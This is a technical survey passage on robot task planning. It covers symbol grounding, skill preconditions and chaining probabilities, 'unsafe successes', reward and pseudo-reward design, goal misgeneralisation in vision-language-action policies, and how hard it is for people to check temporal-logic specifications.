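Swapped symbols become dangerous when someone reuses them for another task. If the next task is to fetch the gem and leave the pickaxe, an agent with swapped symbols will fetch the pickaxe, and its reward machine will wrongly record a success. Marconato and colleagues warn that swaps can harm transfer to new tasks, but they do not measure how often this happens.

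The order of events can help the robot learn the correct meanings of symbols. In the correct reward machine for the mug, the robot must wash the mug before storing it. If the robot had learned `washed` and `stored` the wrong way round, a proper run would produce the label `stored` and then `washed`. The machine would end in u₁ and predict no reward, although the robot had received one, so the swap could be detected in training. With the faulty machine, the swap would go undetected because that machine accepts the two events in either order.

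*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn the labelling function for agents that follow many temporal-logic instructions. Earlier work on such agents usually assumed that the symbols already had correct detectors. A varied set of instructions should rule out more shortcuts than a single task, for the same reason that comparisons and products help with addition. The instructions would still not separate the gem from the pickaxe if every one of them treated the two alike.

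### Predicates invented to make plans work

Planners can also acquire symbols because those symbols lead to success. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, gave a simulated robot a set of motor skills, the predicates in its goals and almost empty action descriptions. The system invents the rest of its predicates like this:

1. The robot makes plans with the predicates it has, carries them out and records where each skill succeeded or failed.
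2. A vision-language model sees some of these records and proposes new predicates. Each is a short Python program that can read the robot's sensors or ask the vision-language model a question, such as whether the jug is inside the coffee machine.
3. A search selects a small set of predicates that separates the situations where each skill worked from those where it failed. Once there are enough successful plans, the search also considers how efficiently the robot can plan.
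4. The system uses the selected predicates to learn preconditions and effects, and the robot tries again.

Such a predicate gets most of its meaning from the question that its program asks the vision-language model. Nobody retrains the model on the robot's results, so a question about pedestrians is unlikely to become a test for red lights. Shortcuts can still enter when the system uses plan success to decide which predicates to keep and where to use them.

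Liang and colleagues describe a robot that learns to make coffee with a single cup. Whenever it pours successfully, the kettle has coffee in it and has just been in the machine. An earlier learning method makes both facts preconditions for pouring. With several cups, the robot then returns the kettle to the machine between cups, and the plans eventually become too long to find. Liang and colleagues instead look for the simplest precondition that also explains the failures. Since an empty kettle pours nothing, their method keeps only the requirement that the kettle contain coffee.

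The full system solved nearly all the test tasks in five simulated environments, about as many as a planner with handwritten predicates. The test tasks had more objects than the training tasks, so the results are evidence that the predicates generalized. The researchers measured solved tasks and planning effort, but they did not check whether each predicate matched a person's understanding of its name.

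The researchers built in the predicate `IsJugFilled` because the vision-language model could not reliably tell whether the jug was full. The coffee results therefore show that the system can choose the right precondition, but not that it can invent this predicate.

In another environment, some blocks were too heavy to lift. Liang and colleagues first planned to make the heavy and light blocks look like different materials, but the vision-language model could not consistently apply the predicates it proposed, `IsWood` and `IsMetal`. Black and white blocks also failed, but red and green ones worked. A colour predicate predicts which blocks the robot can lift only as long as colour corresponds to weight. If a heavy block had the light blocks' colour, the planner would presumably plan to lift it.

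One of the printed predicates may have a misleading name. `JugTilted` is true when the jug's recorded rotation is more than 0.1 from zero. The jug can start at any rotation, and the robot may have to twist it before picking it up, so the predicate seems to track which way the jug is facing, not whether it is tipping over. That is enough for planning how to pick up the jug, but if someone later used the symbol in the rule "never tilt a full jug", the robot might avoid turning the jug but still spill the coffee.

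## Skill preconditions and the chaining of skills

A robot can have the right goal, reliable detectors and symbols with the right meanings, and still get stuck halfway through its plan. Suppose the kitchen robot opens the drawer but leaves the gap too narrow for the gripper that holds the passport. Both skills work as their designers expected, but the second cannot start from the state the first leaves behind.

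### When one skill can follow another

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out what a planner must know to rule this out. Each symbol names a set of states, and two such sets matter for each skill o: the initiation set I(o), where the skill can start, and the image. The image contains the states where the skill may end if it starts somewhere in a set X:

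Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′|s, o) > 0 for some s in X}

Here P(s′|s, o) is the probability that skill o ends in state s′ after starting in s. Suppose the robot begins somewhere in a set Z₀ and has a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ. The planner computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), then Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂), and so on. The plan is certain to run if and only if each set lies inside the initiation set of the next skill:

Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ I(oⱼ) for every j from 1 to n

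If opening the drawer always leaves a gap of 20 to 30 cm and putting the passport inside requires at least 18 cm, the two skills pass the test. They fail if the second skill requires at least 22 cm. The sets would still overlap, so the robot would often succeed, but a gap of 21 cm would stop it.

Symbols for initiation sets and images are enough to apply this test, and so to judge whether any plan can run. They are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to check the same condition for each pair of consecutive skills. A goal can be treated as an extra skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states.

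A skill's image, the set of states it can end in from a given set of starting states, can be very hard to compute, so Konidaris and colleagues look for skills that end in the same set of states wherever they start. "Walk through the door you are facing" does not qualify, because each door leads to a different room, but a designer can split it into one skill per door. The robot then compares every pair of skills once and stores the results as a graph, so it can plan without repeating the comparisons.

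Most robot skills change only a few things, such as the position of one mug. For these, Konidaris and colleagues list the variables that each skill changes and assume that the rest stay the same, which lets them translate the model into PDDL. They tried this in a simulated playroom with 20 skills, where a monkey cries out if a ball hits a bell while the lights are off and music is playing. An ordinary planner took less than three milliseconds to find a plan that makes the monkey cry out.

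The strict version of the test works poorly with sets learned from data. In the playroom, moving the hand to a button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button in each direction, which is exactly the range that pressing requires. One learned classifier put the limit for pressing at about 0.046 in one direction. A hand that stopped at 0.048 would be close enough to press the button but outside the learned limit, so the planner would rule out pressing after moving.

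### Chaining with probabilities

The probabilistic version replaces each set with probabilities. The initiation set becomes the probability that the skill can start in each state, and the image becomes a distribution over the states where the skill may end. If eⱼ means that the robot can execute the skill in step j, the chance that the whole plan runs is

P(e₁) × P(e₂|e₁) × … × P(eₙ|e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

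Suppose the robot has to pick up a mug and hang it on a hook. The handle faces the robot 80% of the time. Picking up the mug is always possible when the handle faces the robot, and possible half the time when it faces away:

P(e₁) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The robot can hang the mug only if it is holding it by the handle. It gets this grip 90% of the time when the handle faces it, and never when the handle faces away. Among the runs in which it picks up the mug, the chance that it can go on to hang it is

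P(e₂|e₁) = (0.8 × 1 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.8

The plan therefore runs with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

*Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) describes a shortcut that stores one number for each ordered pair of skills, the probability that the second can start right after the first. This works if that probability does not depend on where the first skill started, but for the mug it depends on which way the handle faced. An engineer who tested the skills with half the handles facing away would store 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 instead of 0.8. Splitting the skill in two, one for each handle direction, would solve the problem.

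### Ten skills that each work 95% of the time

If a plan uses ten skills, each works 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the plan to succeed 90% of the time, each skill would have to work about 99% of the time. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance that all ten skills work |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 60% |
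| At most one skill fails in any run | 50% |
| All ten fail together, for example because the camera lens is dirty | 95% |
| The first skill works 95% of the time, but each later one works only 85% of the time from where the last one ended | 22% |
| Failures are independent, and the robot can retry each skill once with the same chance of success | 98% |

The first three rows describe skills with a 95% success rate. The later skills in the fourth row might also have scored 95% when engineers tested them from tidy starting positions. But the chaining formula uses each skill's success rate in the states that earlier skills leave behind, and that rate can be much lower.

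The last row holds only if the robot notices each failure and the cause doesn't persist. In *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) tested retries with a robot arm that builds and rearranges towers of four blocks. They used simulated scenes to train classifiers for predicates such as "block X is in the gripper". Before each skill, the robot checks its preconditions. If one is false, the robot goes back to the nearest earlier skill in the plan that can start. If it finds none, or has retried a skill too often, it makes a new plan.

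| Method | Stacking, simulated (250 trials) | Reordering, simulated (250 trials) | Stacking, real robot (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries or replanning | 91.6% | 84.0% | 1 success |
| Retries only | 95.6% | 89.2% | 6 successes |
| Retries and replanning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 8 successes |

Stacking four blocks should take three grasps and three placements. If those six steps were independent and equally reliable, a 91.6% success rate would correspond to 98.5% per step, and one success in ten would correspond to 68%. The 68% figure is very uncertain because it rests on only ten trials, but the comparison shows how a moderate drop in each skill's reliability can ruin a plan. Retrying was not enough if a falling tower sent a block out of reach, because the robot then needed a new plan that began by pulling the block back.

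### A plan that runs can still be the wrong plan

Andersen and Konidaris define a plan as successful if it can run to completion, "regardless of the reward". By that definition, throwing away the passport is a success. Symbols that are sufficient for planning may therefore leave out things people care about.

A robot may sometimes chip a mug when putting it down. If every later skill can start equally well with a chipped mug, the planner needs no symbol for the chip. The chipped and intact outcomes also count as equivalent under the weaker of the two conditions that Konidaris and colleagues give for ignoring where a skill started. That condition requires only that the difference never affects whether another skill can start.

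Their probabilistic version can also estimate a plan's expected reward, which Konidaris notes is impossible with symbols that name only sets of states. A designer using this version could penalize chips, but someone would have to think of chips first, and the planner would account only for their average penalty.

A skill's fixed set of possible end states also limits which goals a planner can guarantee. Suppose the skill for putting the passport away sometimes leaves it open and sometimes shut. No plan ending with that skill can guarantee a shut passport, so a planner that requires certainty would reject the goal "the passport is shut in the drawer". If the owner dropped the word "shut" to get a plan, the written goal would no longer match the intended one.

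*SkillWrapper*, which invents predicates from camera images, shows how symbols based only on preconditions can miss a skill's purpose. One of its robots could spread peanut butter, but no other skill depended on whether the peanut butter had been spread. The system therefore has a second rule, which proposes a predicate when a successful attempt and a failed one appear to have the same effects. This can produce a symbol for spread peanut butter. But if the robot drops crumbs on a passport whether or not the spreading succeeds, neither rule would produce a symbol for the crumbs.

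### When the model of a skill is wrong

A symbolic precondition is a statement in the planner's vocabulary, while a learned policy works in some set of physical states that may never have been written down. The skill contract is supposed to keep the two consistent. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) uses such a contract, but its predicates could not fully express when each policy works. In a coffee-making task, the robot sometimes had to rotate the pot before it could grasp the handle, but no predicate described the pot's orientation.

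The table shows three ways to break the contract.

| Error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too wide | The planner thinks the robot can pick up any mug on the table, but the gripper cannot reach a handle that faces away | Competence failure: the mug stays where it is |
| Precondition too narrow | The planner thinks the robot can carry only empty mugs, but it can also carry full ones | A different plan, or no plan |
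| Effect asserted without being observed | The passport slips from the gripper, but the planner still records that it is in the drawer | False success |

A precondition that is too wide tends to be noticed, because the robot tries the skill and fails. One that is too narrow can persist, because the planner never uses the skill outside the stated conditions. *SkillWrapper* reduces this problem during exploration, because it can deliberately include attempts that its model predicts will fail. If one succeeds, the system widens the precondition.

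The narrow precondition in the table can also cause a false success, as the extra precondition did in the earlier example where the robot washed the passport. If the owner asks for a mug of tea but the written goal is only that the mug be on the desk, the robot pours the tea down the sink before carrying the mug there. If the goal also requires a full mug, the planner finds no plan, even though the robot could have carried the tea.

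Silver and colleagues use a common learning method that can produce preconditions like this. It keeps every fact about the objects involved that is true at the start of every successful demonstration. If 90% of mugs are empty, the chance that ten random demonstrations all use empty mugs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 demonstrations, it falls to 0.5%. But if the person giving the demonstrations always empties the mug first, more demonstrations will not help.

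In the third row, the outcome depends on what the robot checks. Mukherjee and colleagues use a skill's effects only to make the plan. During execution, their robot checks the next skill's preconditions and the goal conditions. These checks would catch a dropped passport if the next skill required the robot to be holding it. They would miss a tap left running after the robot filled a kettle, unless a later skill or the goal required the tap to be off.

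Quartey introduces PACTS, which trains each skill to output its movements together with a forecast of which predicates will become true. The forecasts help the planner follow progress, but they are "predictions rather than independent measurements". The planning loop stops when the forecast predicates satisfy the goal, and the last forecast is made just before the last movement. If the robot were handling a passport and it slipped during that movement, the robot would still record a success.

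In a simulated task of pushing two blocks past a barrier, the best version of PACTS predicted predicates with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for a system that used separate models for movements and predicates. On two harder simulated tasks, PACTS was more accurate in two of four configurations and less accurate in the other two. Its accuracy on those tasks ranged from 82.5% to 90.7%.

### Learning preconditions and effects from experience

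*SkillWrapper* gives three standards for a model of a robot's skills:

- A model is correct if it identifies exactly the states where each skill will succeed and exactly the states that count as success.
- It is sound if every skill in every plan it allows can run and has the predicted symbolic effects. The definition leaves out cases in which the model predicts two different effects for the same skill.
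- It is complete if it contains a matching plan for every sequence of skills that would really reach a goal.

The system starts with no predicates or action descriptions, and learns them by repeating these steps:

1. A foundation model proposes sequences of skills, and the system picks one that offers a useful mix of expected successes and failures and tries pairs of skills it has rarely seen together.
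2. The robot carries out the sequence and records images from before and after each skill, along with whether the skill succeeded.
3. If the current model cannot tell a success from a failure, the foundation model looks at the two cases and suggests a predicate that separates them. The system keeps the predicate if it helps to explain the whole record.
4. The system groups successful attempts by their effects and takes the facts common to each group's starting states as preconditions.

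The researchers tested the learned models on 50 problems in a simulated kitchen. Ten were impossible, and the planner passed those if it returned no plan. The table shows the average over five runs.

| Source of the planning model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
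| Learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

Soundness is not enough, because the model in the last row identified every impossible problem but found almost no plans for possible ones. The third model had access to the true value of every predicate in its vocabulary, yet it often produced plans for impossible problems. Its vocabulary probably lacked distinctions that some preconditions needed, which made those preconditions too broad.

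SkillWrapper did less well on a real robot arm. Over three runs with five impossible problems each, it recognized 10 of the 15 as impossible. The expert's model recognized seven, perhaps because GPT-5 still had to judge from images which predicates were true.

*SkillWrapper* also proves that, once the system has resolved every conflicting pair, its model is consistent with every attempt it has recorded. With enough further exploration, the average error approaches zero, but this result assumes that the foundation model always labels predicates correctly, and it covers only the kinds of sequences the robot tries while exploring. A planner may select other sequences, including ones that score well because the model is wrong about them.

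Both results assume that the robot's record of which attempts succeeded is correct. If a skill is recorded as successful whenever the gripper closes, the system will learn the conditions under which the gripper closes.

Silver and colleagues deal with imperfect preconditions by testing plans in a simulator before the robot moves. Their planner first finds a sequence of skills using only the symbols. For each skill, a neural network proposes an exact state to aim for, such as a particular grip on a stick, and the planner simulates the policy to see whether it reaches that state. If repeated attempts fail, the planner tries another sequence. In one task, a robot must press several buttons, but no predicate represents whether it can reach them. A plan to press them all by hand fails in simulation, and the planner eventually finds one that uses the stick. A precondition that is too wide therefore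 leads to a different plan instead of a competence failure.

After training on 1,000 demonstrations, this system solved 83.6% to 99.4% of tasks in each of four simulated environments. A single network trained to imitate the same demonstrations solved 0.2% to 23.8%, though it had no access to the simulator. The planner's simulator predicted the results of every movement perfectly, which no simulator of a real kitchen would do. The planner accepts a simulated skill once it reaches the right symbolic state, so it can accept a movement that knocks over the glass beside the mug if no predicate describes that glass.

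## Behaviour inside a skill that the planner cannot see

Suppose the kitchen robot has to put a plate in the dishwasher, and a glass stands between the plate and the dishwasher. The skill can start when the plate is on the table and the gripper is empty, and it stops when the plate is in the dishwasher. On one run, the arm takes the shortest path, knocks the glass to the floor and then lowers the plate into the rack. Every listed effect is true, so the planner records a success and moves on to the next item.

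The skill contract restricts only the first and last states of a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T. It doesn't restrict the states in between, or any part of the last state that has no symbol. The right detector could find broken glass on the floor after the run. But if the arm swings a carving knife past someone's face, the final state is the same as after a careful run, so checking it wouldn't reveal the danger.

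Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, call a run of this kind an "unsafe success". In their main example, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. The bottle falls, the can reaches the plate and the goal checker reports success. Their benchmark has 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe way to reach the same goal. In 27 tasks the hazard exists before the robot moves anything, as in the can example. In 40 it arises during the movement, and in 30 it appears at the end, for example when an orange rolls off a plate just after the goal becomes true.

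*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such runs are by adding safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. The rules are strict enough that moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm counts as a violation, so many of these runs would do no damage in a real kitchen. But a higher success rate did not reliably mean safer movement. On LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but kept to the rules in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

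### The skill's own reward

Training determines how the arm moves, not the planner's list of effects, so the training objective is a second place where someone has to specify a goal.

*Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) gives each skill symbolic preconditions, a policy and symbolic effects. The policy receives a fixed reward φ when the effects hold and the environment's ordinary reward at every other step. If the environment gives no penalty for broken glasses, training does not discourage breaking them and may even encourage it. Suppose φ is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the path through the glasses takes eight steps while the path around them takes ten. The returns are 0.9⁷ = 0.478 and 0.9⁹ = 0.387, so training favours the path through the glasses.

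The owner could add `(not (broken glass))` to the planner's goal, but this would not change the movements of a skill that has already been trained. A skill trained by imitation has no written reward, and its goal depends on what the demonstrations happen to have in common.

### When every skill is optimal and the whole is not

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguished two kinds of optimal policy for a task that a designer has split into subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the split allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A subtask's own reward is the whole task's reward plus a pseudo-reward, which the designer attaches to the states where the subtask ends.

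In this example, adapted from Dietterich, a robot carries a plate from S to the dishwasher at D and loses 1 point per move. A wall separates the two rooms, and the arrows mark doorways that the robot can pass through in one move.

```
dining room       kitchen
  .   .     →     .   .   D
  .   .     |     .   .   .
  .   .     |     .   .   .
  S   .     |     .   .   .
  .   .     →     .   .   .
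```

The robot has one skill for leaving the dining room and another for reaching the dishwasher from anywhere in the kitchen.

| Doorway | Moves to leave the dining room | Moves from there to the dishwasher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If both doorways have a pseudo-reward of 0, the first skill's best policy is to use the lower one, which loses 3 points instead of 5. The second skill then takes the shortest route from there. Each skill is optimal for its own reward, but the robot makes nine moves when the same two skills could have finished the task in seven.

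Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper doorway and −6 for the lower one would fix this, because the first skill would then compare −7 with −9. But the designer must know what comes next to choose those numbers. If the plate belonged in the bottom right corner of the kitchen, the two values would have to be swapped. Recursive optimality is attractive because it avoids this dependence, so a robot can learn a skill once and reuse it in other tasks. As a compromise, Dietterich suggests training a few versions of the skill with different pseudo-rewards and letting the higher level choose among them.

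A badly defined ending can do more damage. Suppose the kitchen skill ends successfully when the robot either reaches the dishwasher or leaves the kitchen. From the lower doorway, the dishwasher is six moves away and the dining room is one, so the best policy is to go straight back. The robot then shuttles between the rooms forever, even though both skills succeed every time. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make. Counting only reaching the dishwasher as success fixes this one.

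### Limits on lost value

Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, worked out how much reward an agent can lose by choosing among skills instead of individual movements. They group states into abstract states, such as rooms. Each skill can start anywhere in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. The lost value is

L = min_π max_s [V\*(s) − V^π(s)]

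Here V\*(s) is the best possible return from state s, and V^π(s) is the return from a policy π that picks one skill for each abstract state. Suppose every abstract state has a skill that is at most ε worse than the best behaviour there, wherever it starts, provided the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Then

L ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

The agent loses at most ε on the first skill, γε on the second, γ²ε on the third and so on, so its total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

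In the grid, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot uses the upper doorway when both are equally close. The worst starting point is the cell to the right of S, where the robot makes eight moves instead of six. Its return is −5.70 instead of −4.69, so ε is about 1.01 and the limit is 10.1. The actual loss is only 1.01, because the robot uses the flawed skill once.

Abel and colleagues also prove a converse: if every available skill is more than η worse than the best behaviour from some starting point, every policy that uses those skills loses more than η in value. One badly trained skill can therefore break the guarantee for the whole task if the agent has no alternative to it. But adding alternatives can make learning harder. In a test with four rooms, a learning algorithm given more skills found worse policies from the same amount of experience, even though a near-optimal policy was always available.

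Another condition compares where a skill ends and the reward it collects with those of the best behaviour. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the limit on the loss as (ε_R + |S| ε_T R_max) / (1 − γ)², where ε_R and ε_T are the largest differences in reward and in discounted end-state probabilities, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. For the grid's 25 cells, a probability difference of 0.001 allows a loss of 2.5 times the largest reward. For a robot with millions of possible states, the limit would be too loose to use.

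Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, start from a fixed set of skills and learn a compact description φ(s) of each state. The description has to predict where each skill will end, and whether it can start, as well as the full state does. When it does so only approximately, the error in the value of running skill o under any policy is at most

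(√ε_R + γ V_max √ε_T) / (1 − γ)

In this formula, ε_R and ε_T limit the squared errors in predicted rewards and end states, and V_max is the largest possible value.

All of these limits concern the written reward. In the dishwasher example, that reward has no term for the glass, so the skill that smashes it has a lost value of zero, while the careful skill, which takes two steps longer, has a lost value of 0.09. A good abstract model might predict the broken glass, but a planner that maximizes the written reward would gain no reward by preventing it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris treat the environment's reward as the cost of running a skill, so designers who think of breakages can add a penalty for them there.

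### Skills that learn a different goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when its training objective was right. Researchers named this goal misgeneralisation in the early 2020s, after seeing it in agents that played simple games. In a well-known case, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

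Robot policies now have a similar problem with instructions. A higher-level model often calls a skill by sending it a short sentence. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes this arrangement in two systems, Hi Robot and π0.5. The planner's choice matters only if the sentence determines what the arm does.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping a familiar scene unchanged and asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. With the usual instructions, all four policies succeeded on at least 98% of the simulated tasks. The table shows which object they went for when the instruction changed.

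| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Object from the scene's usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 completed the task with the wrong object in 90.8% of trials. Jiang and colleagues could still read the name of the requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, so the policies had not simply ignored the words.

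A policy can score almost as well on ordinary benchmarks without using language. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received instructions had a 44.6% success rate across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same type of policy with instructions. When each scene in the training data has one usual task, a policy can fit the data almost as well by doing that task as by following the instruction.

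In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object instead and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always reached for the object's training position, even though another object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

Zhang and colleagues then asked for different objects in unchanged scenes. Three policies kept going to the location from the scene's usual task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. This seems to conflict with the table, where π0.5 usually took the scene's original object. Both results could be true if the original object often stood there.

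π0.5's attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the policy seems to fail because the instruction also affected the arm by a direct route that bypassed the image. On a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs, so a test in familiar scenes would not have revealed the conflict between the routes. A correction that strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

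Neither group put a planner in charge of these policies. But a planner clearing a table would place the same kind of demand on them when it calls for the mug and then the plate in nearly the same scene. If the planner checks only that the gripper is holding something, it will count picking up the wrong object as a success. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) gives each skill a typed contract and checks its result before the next call, which can expose the error if the contract names the object. Both sets of tests used policies fine-tuned on a narrow range of scenes, and more varied training may reduce the problem.

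### Three ways to control what happens during a skill

Designers can constrain the whole movement, describe its effects in more detail or block dangerous commands as they arise. Each approach needs different information.

| Remedy | What needs a symbol or measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint throughout the skill | Everything the constraint mentions, at every step | Harm to anything the constraint leaves out |
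| Richer effect description | Each kind of harm, and the conditions that lead to it | Harm that leaves no trace when the skill ends |
| Shield | Where the hazards are, and how the robot will move next | Hazards the detector overlooks |

Fan and colleagues write their constraints in signal temporal logic, which gives a numerical margin as well as a pass or fail result. For the rule that a bystander object may move no more than 5 mm, the margin is the smallest value of 5 − d(t) during the run, where d(t) is how far the object has moved, in millimetres, by time t. A glass that shifts 3 mm leaves a margin of 2 mm, and one that slides 40 mm gives −35 mm. They also trained π0.5 to prefer runs that their rules classed as safe, and its share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

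The measurements came from a simulator that reports every position and force, which a real robot would have to estimate. Some rules also conflict with the task. A robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues switch off the rule against tilting for that task. In tasks that combine several movements, the rule stays off for the whole run, so it can miss a spill during another movement.

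*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) builds constraints into the learning problem. Each skill maximizes its reward while keeping other quantities above set limits, so that it reaches the next region about as reliably and quickly as the abstract model requires. A designer could limit breakages in the same way, but the limit would apply to an average. For example, a limit of one broken glass per 100 runs would allow about seven broken glasses if the skill ran once a day for two years.

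Richer effect descriptions let the planner avoid the problem before the skill starts. If the robot in the coffee-can example had a predicate for one object leaning on another, "nothing leans on the can" could be a precondition, and the planner would move the bottle first. For the glass, the action model could list `(broken glass)` as an effect whenever the glass stands in the plate's path. Someone must then build a detector for "in the path". With ten objects on the table and one destination, there are 90 pairs of a moved object and another object that might be in its path. Requiring the planner to keep a condition false at every step does not help during the movement, because each of the planner's steps is a whole skill.

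A shield is a program between the policy and the motors that replaces unsafe commands. It has to look further ahead than the next command. Suppose an arm moves towards a glass at 30 cm per second, receives 15 commands per second and can decelerate at 1 m/s². It travels 2 cm between commands but needs 4.5 cm to stop, so a shield that intervenes only when the next command would touch the glass acts too late. The shield must restrict the arm to a set of safe states, where every state has at least one command that keeps the arm in the set.

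*VLSA* (2025) adds a plug-in safety layer of this kind to vision-language-action models and uses a vision-language model to assess hazards. Its benchmark places obstacles near the target or in the arm's way, and scores collisions and task success separately. Both scores matter because a shield can prevent every collision by stopping the arm. If the shield blocks the only route to the dishwasher and reports no cause, the planner registers only that the skill failed and may call it again. A collision shield also doesn't correct a misunderstood instruction. A robot that should fetch the plate could carry the passport to the dishwasher without touching any glasses.

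## Checking a specification before it is used

A planner can prove that its plan satisfies the goal "nothing is on the table" even if the plan puts the owner's passport in the bin. Such a proof shows that a plan or policy π satisfies a formula φ in some model of the world, written π ⊨ φ. It doesn't show that φ is what the owner wanted or that the model is accurate. Engineers call the proof verification and the check against people's real needs validation.

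Researchers can compare a generated specification file with a correct reference, but an owner with a new request has no reference and must validate the file another way.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe, because a proof about the wrong formula gives false assurance. Its evidence on how often formulas are wrong is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Its main figures are Planetarium scores that newer models have far exceeded. It also cites *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), whose system initially translated 16 of 36 sentences correctly into temporal logic. Five experts had written those sentences to be difficult, and the system used Codex, a language model from 2022.

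*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also reports that no study in the review achieved an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. Full-size models had error rates below 10% in the game-testing study by Balyo and colleagues, but those models worked with fixed domain files. The reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

### Can people spot a wrong formula?

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic. They first collected common mistakes from 90 students on a university logic course, then tested three more groups. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

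*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests with other groups, including researchers from a symposium on temporal logic. The table shows how often participants were wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Participants | Wrong English descriptions | Wrong formulas |
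|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium and their research groups | 20% | 34% |
| 24 embedded-systems students | 39% | 63% |

People often left out "always" (`G`). Without it, `washed → F stored` applies only to the first step, so if the robot washes the mug on step 3, the formula doesn't require it to put the mug away.

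Another common mistake was to think that x U y can hold even if y never happens. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made it when describing formulas. An owner who made the same mistake would not realize that ¬stored U washed requires the robot to wash the mug.

Auditing a specification takes more than describing it accurately, because the owner has to consider every behaviour the formula allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could do this, using 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. In a game of capture the flag, the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red players. A specification in signal temporal logic limited how blue could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

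Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose, which an audit most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

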